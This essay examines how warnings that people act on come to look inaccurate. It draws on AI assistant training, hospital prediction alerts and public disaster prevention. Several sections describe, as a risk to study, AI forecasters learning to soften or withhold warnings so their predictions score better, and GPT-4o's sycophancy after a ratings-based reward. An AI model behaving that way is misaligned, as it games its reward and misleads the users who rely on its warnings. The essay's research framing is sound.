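General chatbots learn from live users too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more eager to please, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company thought the new reward had probably contributed to the change by weakening the influence of the main reward.

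A thumbs-up doesn't measure accuracy, but a user who rates the rent warning on Friday might give it a thumbs-down because the payment cleared. Training on ratings given in hindsight would make that judgment part of the reward. The tools exist to reward a live assistant according to whether its warnings came true, but no developer appears to have said publicly that it does this, and we lack evidence that anyone has.

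If a developer did combine them, reinforcement learning would automatically take the warning's effect into account. The parking assistant's forecast would drift from 80% towards 47.5%, even if the training procedure had no information showing that the better scores came from how drivers responded.

The training methods used for news questions compare several attempts at the same question, but a live user can read only one of them. If the developer scored the unread attempts against what happened after the user read that one, no attempt would score better than the others for having steered the user. Attempts that gave the harm a low probability would still score best whenever the warning prevented it.

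### Does the model have to understand its influence?

A model can end up softening its warnings without modelling how people react to them. Suppose a developer repeatedly refits the parking assistant to the latest share of drivers who got a fine. The assistant first reports 80%, and 22% of drivers get a fine. It then reports 22%, so fewer drivers move and 64% get a fine. The swings shrink until the report settles at the fixed point, 46.5%. This is only one percentage point below the report that a perfectly calculating assistant would choose, and both reports mislead drivers about the risk of staying put.

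The difference can be much larger when people act at a threshold. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without that care and 20% with it.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|
| States the risk without extra care | 90% | 20% |
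| Keeps adjusting to recent outcomes | Moves back and forth around 70% | About 70% |
| Chooses the number with the best expected score | Exactly 70% | 90% |

When the forecast is above the threshold, most patients survive, so the forecaster in the middle row lowers it. When it falls below the threshold, most patients die, so the forecaster raises it again. Hudson notes that the forecast never settles. With the Brier score and small adjustments, it hovers around the point where it matches the average death rate, so about two patients in seven get the extra care. A forecaster that works out its own effect stops at exactly 70%, where nobody gets the extra care. Its Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.65 for the forecaster whose 90% warning saves most patients.

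Hudson then lists several ways a model could come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately training it to. One is search, in which the model considers several possible forecasts and picks the one it expects to score best. A developer might build this in, or the model might learn to do it while reasoning. Either way, the model has to predict how readers will respond to each forecast, so this route does require it to understand its influence. It also has to at least act as if it cared about the score.

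Selection between models can create this pressure under much weaker conditions. Suppose a company trains two parking assistants entirely on settled questions. One gives drivers the specific warning from the earlier comparison, and the other gives the vague one. The company tests each on 1,000 drivers who face a 95% risk. The vague assistant is correct for about 855 drivers and the specific one for about 190, so the company keeps the vague one because it is more accurate. This happens even though neither assistant changed during the trial or has any information about why it was kept or dropped.

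Companies already run trials of this kind. OpenAI compares candidate models on a small share of users before release, looking at ratings and patterns of use, and Cursor tested Composer in a similar way. If a company added forecast accuracy to these measures, training on settled questions would no longer be enough to protect its models' warnings.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect of selection in very simple experiments. In one, a learner had to predict two random quantities, and the best honest prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often came to sacrifice current accuracy to make later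 rounds easier. In a related test, the learner's whole strategy was a single adjustable number, so it could not understand anything.

On a simulated news site, selecting recommendation systems for accuracy similarly made readers' interests change faster. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, selection caused more change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that better predictors may be more exposed to this pressure. The simulation assumed that recommendations change what readers like, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

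The remaining route on Hudson's list that applies to present methods is generalisation. A model trained only on settled questions could learn to report what it believes, or it could learn to report whatever will score best. The two habits produce the same forecasts during training, so the rewards can't distinguish them. They come apart only when people start acting on the forecasts. In the 2024 version of the paper, Hudson describes this as a model entering a setting where "it knows it can influence the outcome", while the 2025 version says only that it can. The stronger wording seems right for deliberate steering, since a model unaware of its influence would have no reason to change its forecasts. (Hudson also lists powerful models developed without gradient-based training, but doesn't say how they would work.)

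This route is the hardest to assess. The models in the forecasting projects might well have learned to report their beliefs, which is simpler than working out how a reader will respond. Their high scores on settled questions are not evidence for or against this.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to reward a language model for accurate predictions while simulated users act on its warnings. A non-exhaustive search found no published experiment of this kind.

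The closest evidence is Hudson's own simulation, which trained small neural networks to predict what would follow from each of eight possible actions, while a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. The training calculation deliberately included each prediction's effect on that choice. Without a safeguard, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took and less accurate about the full set. The decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than with the scoring method Hudson proposes. So a predictor can learn to steer a decision-maker towards predictable choices when its training includes the decision-maker's reactions. But the experiment involved no language or warnings, and it built in the connection between predictions and choices, which a language model would have to discover through trial and error.

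Researchers could run the missing test with existing tools. Liang and colleagues have already trained chatbots on simulated customers, and a similar set-up could use parking fines, late bills and missed flights. The simulation would record the true risk in each case, so the experimenters could check whether an ignored or averted danger was real, which no real user can do.

Three copies of the same model would train on the same cases with the same right-or-wrong reward. Users would not read the first copy's warnings. They would heed the second copy's warnings enough to remove half the risk, and the third's enough to remove nine tenths. At a risk of 80%, the dividing line is h = 0.75, so the earlier formula predicts that the first two copies will keep warning and the third will stop. If the third copy couldn't stay silent, its messages should become vaguer. A version using the Brier score would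 test whether stated risks fall from 80% towards 47.5% when users respond like the drivers in the parking example.

The experimenters would need to record how often each model tried silence or vague wording, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. A chatbot that always warns because of its earlier training might never try silence, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about the reward's effect. Simulated users that follow fixed rules, such as moving the car only if the message names a street and a time, would give exact control over h. Language models playing the users would be more realistic but might respond to details that people ignore, so the experimenters should compare them with human readers in a smaller trial.

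The same set-up could distinguish between Hudson's routes. The experimenters could stop training the copy whose warnings went unread and give it users who listen, telling it about these users in only half the cases. If its warnings became softer only when it knew about them, that would point to search or generalisation. To test selection, the experimenters could train twenty copies on unread warnings, try them all on users who listen, and keep the five with the most accurate forecasts. If those five gave vaguer warnings than the other fifteen, selection alone would have caused the difference.

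## What happens to the measured accuracy of medical alerts once doctors act on them?

Researchers have yet to publish that experiment, but hospitals already use prediction software whose warnings people act on. The software uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of something like kidney failure or death, and alerts staff if the risk is high. They can then treat the patient, and the hospital records what happens whether or not they do.

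*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical self-defeating warning. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, will probably have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the fall does not happen, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

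Suppose such a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 40% risk if staff do nothing, and treatment halves that risk. The predicted event would happen to 400 of them without treatment but happens to only 200 with it, so the share of alerts that come true falls from 40% to 20%. Of the 800 alerts with no event after them, 600 were false alarms and 200 were averted harms, but the hospital's records don't show which were which.

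Other common measures get worse too. Suppose the hospital has another 9,000 patients whom the model doesn't flag, and 2% of them have the event.

| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the event | 580 | 380 |
| Alerts that come true | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the event whom the model flagged) | 69% | 53% |
| Specificity (share of patients without the event whom the model left unflagged) | 94% | 92% |

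Both columns describe the same model and the same patients. All three accuracy measures are worse in the second column, although 200 fewer patients came to harm. Specificity hardly changes, because 200 averted harms are few compared with the 9,420 patients who would have been fine anyway. The Brier score for the flagged patients improves, from 0.24 to 0.20, because a stated risk of 40% is closer to 0% (no event) than to 100% (event). So acting on an alert worsens several scores that hospitals commonly use, but not every score.

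### Why good alerts seem to wear out

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the better a model and the treatments it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the example, if treatment prevented three quarters of the events, only 10% of alerts would come true. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, point out that clinicians' trust in an algorithm can also change as they gain experience with it. If trust grows, staff become more likely to heed alerts, and measured accuracy can keep falling even though the software hasn't changed.

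An unchanged model is still just as good at finding patients in danger, but retraining it can cause harm. A common remedy for falling measured accuracy is to retrain the model on recent records, which in the example show a risk of 20% for patients whose untreated risk is 40%. If the hospital displays alerts only above 30%, the retrained model stops flagging these patients, staff stop treating them early, and 400 have the event instead of 200. The next retraining would bring the alerts back, much as Hudson's intensive care forecast kept moving back and forth around its threshold.

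Lenert and colleagues warned that refitting may not be the best response, and proposed building the treatments into the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agreed about the problem in their published reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, but thought this solution insufficient. Doctors don't choose whom to treat at random, so a model that just takes treatment as an input can't separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons for giving it. Sperrin and colleagues want the model to estimate p, the patient's risk if nobody intervened. Otherwise, they argue, it will class high-risk patients as low-risk (as happened with the asthma patients), and updating a successful model will make the error worse.

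### Simulated doctors, real patients

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used a simulation to try to measure how much accuracy alerts lose once doctors act on them. They took real records of about 130,000 critical care patients in New York and Boston and edited the recorded outcomes of some patients, as if an alert had saved them. No doctor saw an alert during the simulation, and no patient's treatment changed.

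In the first scenario, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths after admission to intensive care. They applied it to the next period, changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, retrained the model with the altered records included, and repeated the process. After each update they reset the alert threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths, so any loss of accuracy would show up mainly as extra false alarms.

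When they changed only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining cut the model's specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so 730 of every 1,000 survivors had an alert, up from 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as Sperrin and colleagues would expect.

The final version appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. I.M. Matters (2023), a newsletter for internal medicine doctors, reports the paper's main results as relative losses (a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 39%).

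| Simulated scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts deaths, then retrains it | 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts deaths | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

In the second scenario, one alert could distort the data used to build another. Kidney injury often precedes death in intensive care, so preventing the injury can also prevent the death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the preprint's training data for this scenario, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. A team building its first model to predict deaths could therefore be using data already affected by a kidney-injury alert.

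The third scenario is harder to interpret because some loss of accuracy follows directly from an assumption. Vaid and colleagues assumed that when staff act on one model's alert, the patient's condition changes enough to invalidate the other model's prediction, and they didn't count invalid predictions as correct.

The 39% in the first scenario should also be treated cautiously, because the simulation did more than let alerts save some patients. It also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk, and it changed those survivals to deaths. Suppose one patient in ten dies. Among 1,000 patients, the model catches 90 of the 100 deaths, and the simulation changes four or five of them to survivals. The model leaves about 396 survivors unflagged, and the simulation changes about four of those survivals to deaths. At the lowest setting, neglect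 could therefore account for nearly as many changed outcomes as successful warnings do.

Those few extra deaths probably matter a lot because they occur among patients who look healthy, and the model has to flag many more such patients to keep catching 90% of deaths. This might also explain why saving ten times as many patients increased the loss of specificity fairly modestly. The average loss over all the retrainings was 20% when alerts averted 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, and 31% when they averted half. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even without neglect. That seems right, but the 39% figure does not isolate the damage done by successful warnings.

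They also tried two fixes, dropping the patients whose alerts staff had acted on and giving the model an extra input that marked those patients. Both helped on some measures, but neither fully restored specificity in the first scenario. Gotkine (2023), covering the published version for the news service HealthDay, reported that no way of updating the models preserved their performance in every case.

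### When lower accuracy is good news

If successful alerts reduce measured accuracy, perhaps a hospital could treat a fall in accuracy as a sign of success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a mathematical paper by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), gives the conditions under which this works.

In a hypothetical case, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before doctors have a prediction model, they treat either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so care changes for exactly one of the two groups. The share of patients with the feature stays the same.

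Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, which measures how well a model discriminates between patients who will have the event and those who won't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The hospital with 10,000 patients fits these assumptions if nobody was treating the flagged group before. Once treatment starts, the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.72. The unflagged patients get the same care as before and still have a 2% risk, while the risk in the flagged group drops from 40% to 20%. The two groups' risks are now closer, so it is harder to tell from the model's score who will have the event. Under these assumptions, the AUC can fall only if the newly treated patients did better.

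The same reasoning gives a different answer when doctors start from a different policy or use the model to choose patients with a good outlook.

| Doctors use the model to treat | Before the model they treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
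| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The paper's main example belongs in the bottom row. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the treatment for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping. Those patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the AUC rises. A centre that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

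Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case from intensive care. A model predicts that a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital doesn't offer a scarce form of life support to anyone below 10%. Without it, such patients die. When the hospital retrains the model on their records, the predicted chance of survival drops to zero.

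Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the match between stated risks and how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated on the historical records and remains so after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes didn't affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. In the example, the model gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk. If 400 of them still have the event once staff are treating them, the treatment hasn't helped.

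That conclusion is a little too strong. Suppose the cancer centre had found patients whose survival didn't depend on radiotherapy and stopped giving it to them. The model would stay calibrated and those patients would avoid the side effects, which was the aim. The theorem shows only that the model did not improve the outcome it predicts. It also concerns models that give one risk per patient. A conditional forecast of 40% without treatment and 20% with it could be right both before and after doctors start using it.

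Still, the result undermines a common way of checking medical AI. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulatory guidance on monitoring these systems focuses mostly on predictive performance. A regulator who required stable calibration would be requiring alerts that don't change the outcomes they predict.

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the alerts helped patients. Suppose the treatment in the example does nothing, but the hospital begins to serve healthier people, among whom flagged patients have only a 20% risk. It would then record the same 200 events after 1,000 alerts and the same AUC of 0.72. The table assumes that the patients haven't changed, which a real hospital can't take for granted. Real doctors also rarely treat everyone or no one before a model is introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They offer the table as a way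 to look for past harm from models that hospitals adopted without proper testing, and prefer randomised trials for evaluating new models.

Balcarcel, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest checking how often staff follow the advice. If they follow it closely and accuracy still looks poor, the model may be succeeding because staff are preventing the outcomes it predicts. That explanation is unlikely if staff ignore the alerts, since ignored alerts can't have averted much. But following the advice closely doesn't show that the model works, because staff can also respond closely to false alarms.

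### Figures from working hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, in two years of data from five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 patient visits and produced 31,591 alerts. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

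We can't tell from these figures whether accuracy fell once staff began to respond. The researchers couldn't compare TREWS with the alert it replaced, because they had no records of the earlier alerts. The 38% is also a poor test of the effect, because clinicians judged whether the patient had sepsis when they evaluated the alert, and later treatment doesn't change that judgement. The version in use also alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so it was often detecting an illness that had already begun. Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment can't undo a past diagnosis, so this problem affects predictions of future events but not diagnoses of present ones.

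The distinction between detecting sepsis and predicting it is often blurred in practice. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a device from Bayesian Health, which CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* identifies as TREWS. The FDA's clearance document (2026) describes the device's purpose as "early detection and/or risk prediction" of sepsis developing within 24 hours. Prompt antibiotics could make some of the predictions wrong, but not the detections, because in those cases the sepsis is already present.

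TREWS gives a rough idea of how much an alert might change a later outcome. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reviews a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, in which adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of this. If the whole difference came from the response, and a model that predicted death had a similar relative effect, the share of its alerts that came true would fall from 40% to about 33%. That is a much smaller drop than the fall to 20% in the example, and a hospital could easily miss it among its other changes.

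The most direct comparison of accuracy before and after deployment found almost no change. *Development and validation of a machine learning model integrated with the clinical workflow for early detection of sepsis* reports a model's first results in live use, from 1,896 patients at five hospitals over three weeks. The model had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94%.

This is weak evidence against a large, immediate drop, because only 98 of the patients had sepsis and the reported measures change little when harms are averted. Suppose these were the model's true figures without any treatment effect, and staff then prevented half of the sepsis cases it flagged. Sensitivity would fall only to about 83% and specificity to 92%, while the share of alerts that were followed by sepsis would halve, from about 45% to 23%. A hospital would therefore be more likely to notice the effect by tracking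 that share.

Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) discusses a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. Its measured accuracy was 87% with all the data, 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. When a doctor suspects sepsis, the tests and treatments they order enter the record, and a model can use them to predict what the doctor already believes. Treatment can lower measured accuracy while these clues raise it, so a stable figure doesn't prove that the alerts had no effect.

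Van Amsterdam and colleagues use their theory to suggest that a widely used commercial sepsis model may have had low accuracy in an earlier evaluation partly because it benefited patients. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Such a benefit is unlikely to explain much of the low accuracy. If the model would otherwise have caught 60% of cases, staff would have had to prevent two thirds of the cases it flagged to lower that figure to 33%.

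Staff often respond to too few alerts for that. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If they took no action on the rest, the alerts there removed at most about 13% of the risk, even if every response worked perfectly.

The updated Epic model has a similar problem. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If alerts had reduced the risk by 13% there too, about 17% would have had sepsis without treatment, so most flagged patients still wouldn't have developed it. When researchers scored each prediction instead of each hospital stay, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. To attribute such numbers to its product's success, a company would need evidence that staff were acting on the alerts and that their actions worked.

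Researchers could learn more by recording how doctors respond to the alerts as they measure accuracy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) lists as a strength that its data reflect real conditions, since they come from the period just after each hospital introduced the model. But those conditions include any treatment that the alerts prompted. Checking only untreated patients doesn't solve this problem, as Feng and colleagues explain, because the model rated most of those patients as low-risk.

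No one appears to have published evidence that a deployed alert system's accuracy fell because staff prevented the harms it predicted. Preventing a predicted event must have some effect on measured accuracy, because the prediction then counts as wrong, but the size of that effect in real hospitals is unknown.

### People turn the alerts off

Developers fit these medical models to past records, and unlike the AI adviser, the models receive no reward for being right once they are in use. They don't try out different wordings or learn that staying silent earns a better score. If an alert disappears, somebody has retrained the model, raised its threshold or withdrawn it. The hospital evidence therefore supports the claim that heeded warnings can look wrong, but it can't show that a model would learn to withhold them.

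It does show how people could produce a similar result. Suppose a hospital withdraws any alert that comes true less than 30% of the time. The alert in the first example would pass a trial in which staff couldn't see it, because 40% of its warnings would come true. Once staff began treating the flagged patients, the figure would drop to 20% and the hospital would withdraw the alert. The hospital would keep an alert for an equally common event that staff couldn't prevent, because its figure would stay at 40%. After the withdrawal, 400 of the next 1,000 patients the first alert would have flagged would have the event instead of 200, and anyone who ran the old model on their records would find it accurate again.

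## Do people give credit for a disaster that did not happen?

A hospital that withdraws every alert that comes true less than 30% of the time can mistake a warning that prevented harm for a false alarm. Most people who receive warnings have no such formula, but they can make the same mistake when they look back and judge the advice by what happened. Training an assistant on ratings given in hindsight would build that mistake into its reward.

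In 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok named this problem in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, arguing that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give afterwards. People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but Tabarrok doubts that a captain who steered around it would have got much praise. Similarly, if quarantines and local lockdowns stop a pandemic early, the people who put up with them may wonder whether there was ever a threat.

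One of Tabarrok's examples came from a critic of his paper. In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and that more people would get skin cancer. These warnings are easier to defend than most, because researchers had measured the damage over Antarctica and could calculate what further emissions would do. Governments agreed to phase the chemicals out under the Montreal Protocol. The critic cited the warnings as exaggerated because the disaster never came. Someone who has noticed only that there was no disaster doesn't know about the evidence behind the warnings.

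Tabarrok thinks the paradox shapes policy too. He quotes the British inquiry into Covid-19, which found that the country's plans had focused on coping with a disease and not on stopping its spread. He concludes that politicians are rewarded for handling emergencies rather than avoiding them.

### Votes for relief and for prevention

Tabarrok bases that conclusion on Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), a study of five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. For each county, Healy and Malhotra added up federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, over the three years before each election. They then checked whether the president's party did better where spending had gone up.

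Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, and the margin of error allows for a reward at most about a seventh as large as the one for relief. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The government was spending $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

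The paradox would predict this, but voters' inability to see how bad a disaster would have been is only one of several possible explanations that Healy and Malhotra list, and the tests they report concern the others. They found that voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief that communities shared, such as money for clearing debris, won no votes, even though the disasters had clearly happened. This suggests that a president may get no votes for a levee simply because it doesn't give money directly to individuals. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this properly because individuals received only 0.4% of preparedness spending.

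When researchers ask people directly, they get nearly the opposite answer. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief. Because people can favour prevention in a survey without voting for it, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters had approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to them in general elections, slightly above the 75% for such referendums on all subjects.

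The two studies can both be right, because the survey told people what the governor had done, whereas real voters may never hear about a flood wall. Politicians may also keep quiet about prevention because they misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators tend to think voters care more about relief. Healy and Malhotra's paper includes tentative evidence that publicity helps. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere, although they may have differed in other ways.

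Neither study quite tests Tabarrok's claim. Wanting a levee before a flood is different from being grateful for it after ten dry years, and people's interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. (The second question allowed only one answer, so the real decline was probably less steep.)

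### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested more directly how results affect people's judgements. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from his death.

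Twenty students is a small sample, but a much larger study replicated the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. Ratings of the decision were between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded, a large difference. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher when the patient lived.

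When users heed a warning, the outcome is usually good. For example, their rent payment clears. Outcome bias on its own should then make the assistant's advice look better, so users won't necessarily mark down a warning when nothing bad happens.

Baron and Hershey separate two ways a result can affect how people judge a decision. A good result can directly make the decision look better. It can also change how likely the bad result seems to have been, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Their experiments removed this second effect as far as possible by telling people the odds. When a harm is averted, the two effects push in opposite directions. The user is pleased that the rent cleared, but may also decide it would have cleared anyway. The prophet's paradox appears only if the second effect is stronger, and these experiments don't show whether it is.

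How burdensome the precaution was probably matters a lot. Moving $300 between accounts for a few days is very little trouble, so the user has little to resent. A family that has spent three nights in a motel and lost a week's wages before returning to a dry house has had a bad outcome, so outcome bias will lead them to judge more harshly whoever told them to leave.

Baron and Hershey also found, in experiments with gambles for money, that people thought better of a choice when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out badly. This result is more encouraging for people who give warnings, since people do seem to give credit for an avoided loss if they can see it. An assistant that showed its user Thursday's balance without the $300 would be using this effect.

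### How much trust should a quiet week cost?

It can be reasonable for people to trust an assistant somewhat less after it warns of harm that doesn't happen. Baron and Hershey point out that results are fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Most users are in a similar position because they can't check an assistant's reasons.

Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. If nobody acted on a warning, the harm it describes would happen 80% of the time if the assistant is careful and 10% of the time if it is alarmist. The user heeds a warning, and the harm does not happen.

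| How the user reasons | Chance that the assistant is careful |
|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% |
| Knows that the precaution always works | 50% |
| Knows that the precaution removes half the risk | 39% |
| Forgets that the precaution had any effect | 18% |

If the precaution always works, nothing happens whichever kind of assistant gave the warning, so the user should trust the assistant as much as before. If the precaution works half the time, the user should trust it slightly less. Trust falls to 18% because the user mistakenly treats the quiet week as if nobody had taken the precaution. Levmore similarly says that the paradox needs an audience that is rational but not "hyperrational".

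People who hear a warning without the evidence behind it can also infer too much from a quiet period. Benoît and Dubra (2007) model this in *The Problem of Prevention* with an expert who sets safety standards and a worker who has to follow them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both think a part has a 10% chance of being faulty, but the expert's estimate rests on the equivalent of 100 past trials and the worker's on 10. After 24 trials without a fault, the expert's estimate falls to 8.1% and the worker's to 2.9%. The space shuttle had made 24 successful flights before Challenger exploded. Benoît and Dubra also quote the official inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which blamed years without a public injury for turning a belief that reactors were safe into "a conviction". A user who gets a warning from an assistant without the evidence is in much the same position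 as the worker.

The public gets many tornado and hurricane warnings, so researchers can use them to study lost trust. Research on whether people who have lived through many false alarms respond less to the next warning has had mixed results. Even a clear result would not show how people react when a warning prevents a disaster and leaves no evidence that it was right. Forecasters judge tornado and hurricane warnings by whether the storm came, and, as with the river flood, no precaution can change that. People who come home to a flooded living room know that the warning was right, so the false alarms in this research are warnings that proved unnecessary. No published study appears to have compared reactions to unnecessary warnings with reactions to warnings that prevented a disaster.

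### The year 2000 problem

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, which meant that many computers would treat January 2000 as January 1900. Engineers warned of failures in payrolls, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with few serious problems. Historians have described the effort as an overreaction.

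The best evidence that the Y2K danger was real comes from tests done before 2000. Engineers set the clock forward on unrepaired programs, and many of the programs failed. The tests couldn't show how much damage these failures would have caused, because a clerk would probably notice an error such as a bill for a hundred years' interest.

Some faults were harder to notice. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the chance that their baby had Down's syndrome. Staff took months to discover the error.

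Sceptics of the year 2000 repairs point to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late, spent much less and also had few serious problems. Levmore recommends this kind of comparison. If a mayor claims that hiring more police will cut crime, voters can look at nearby cities that didn't hire more. He adds that the comparison can mislead, because criminals may move to those cities. The year 2000 comparison can mislead too, because countries that did little were often running software that American companies had already fixed, and they could copy solutions that others had paid to find.

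The comparison suggests that some of the spending was wasted, since a country could apparently fix many faults cheaply after they appeared. But it shows only the risk to a country that started late when most others had prepared. The risk would have been higher if nobody had acted, though there is no reliable figure for how much higher. The claims that the whole effort was a hoax and that it saved civilisation both go well beyond the evidence.

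### Levmore's doubts

Levmore accepts that the paradox can happen but doubts that it regularly leads to too little precaution. He argues that a leader who fails to prepare for a disaster is likely to lose office if it strikes, and that fear of this should outweigh the lack of thanks for preventing one.

How much it outweighs it depends on how likely the disaster is. Benoît and Dubra model an official who has private information about a risk and wants voters to think him competent. If voters take his actions at face value, and the chance of a disaster during his term is below one half even in the worse case, he does best to behave as if the risk were low, whatever he knows. Before Katrina, the historical record put the chance of a Category 5 hurricane near New Orleans at 2.4% in any four-year term. An official who was certain to lose his job if one struck an unprepared city would still be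 willing to give up only 2.4 percentage points of his chance of re-election to prevent that. (His incentive to keep quiet doesn't depend on the warning working. Nothing happens in most terms because such hurricanes are rare.)

Levmore's argument is stronger for everyday advice. If a user's rent payment has an 80% chance of bouncing and an assistant says nothing, the payment will usually bounce and the user will be angry. An assistant also gives far more warnings than an official does. Levmore expects investors to learn over time how an influential forecaster's predictions affect the market, whereas politicians and ship captains face too few disasters for anyone to learn much. A user who gets a warning every week could learn, but only if some of the harms remain visible.

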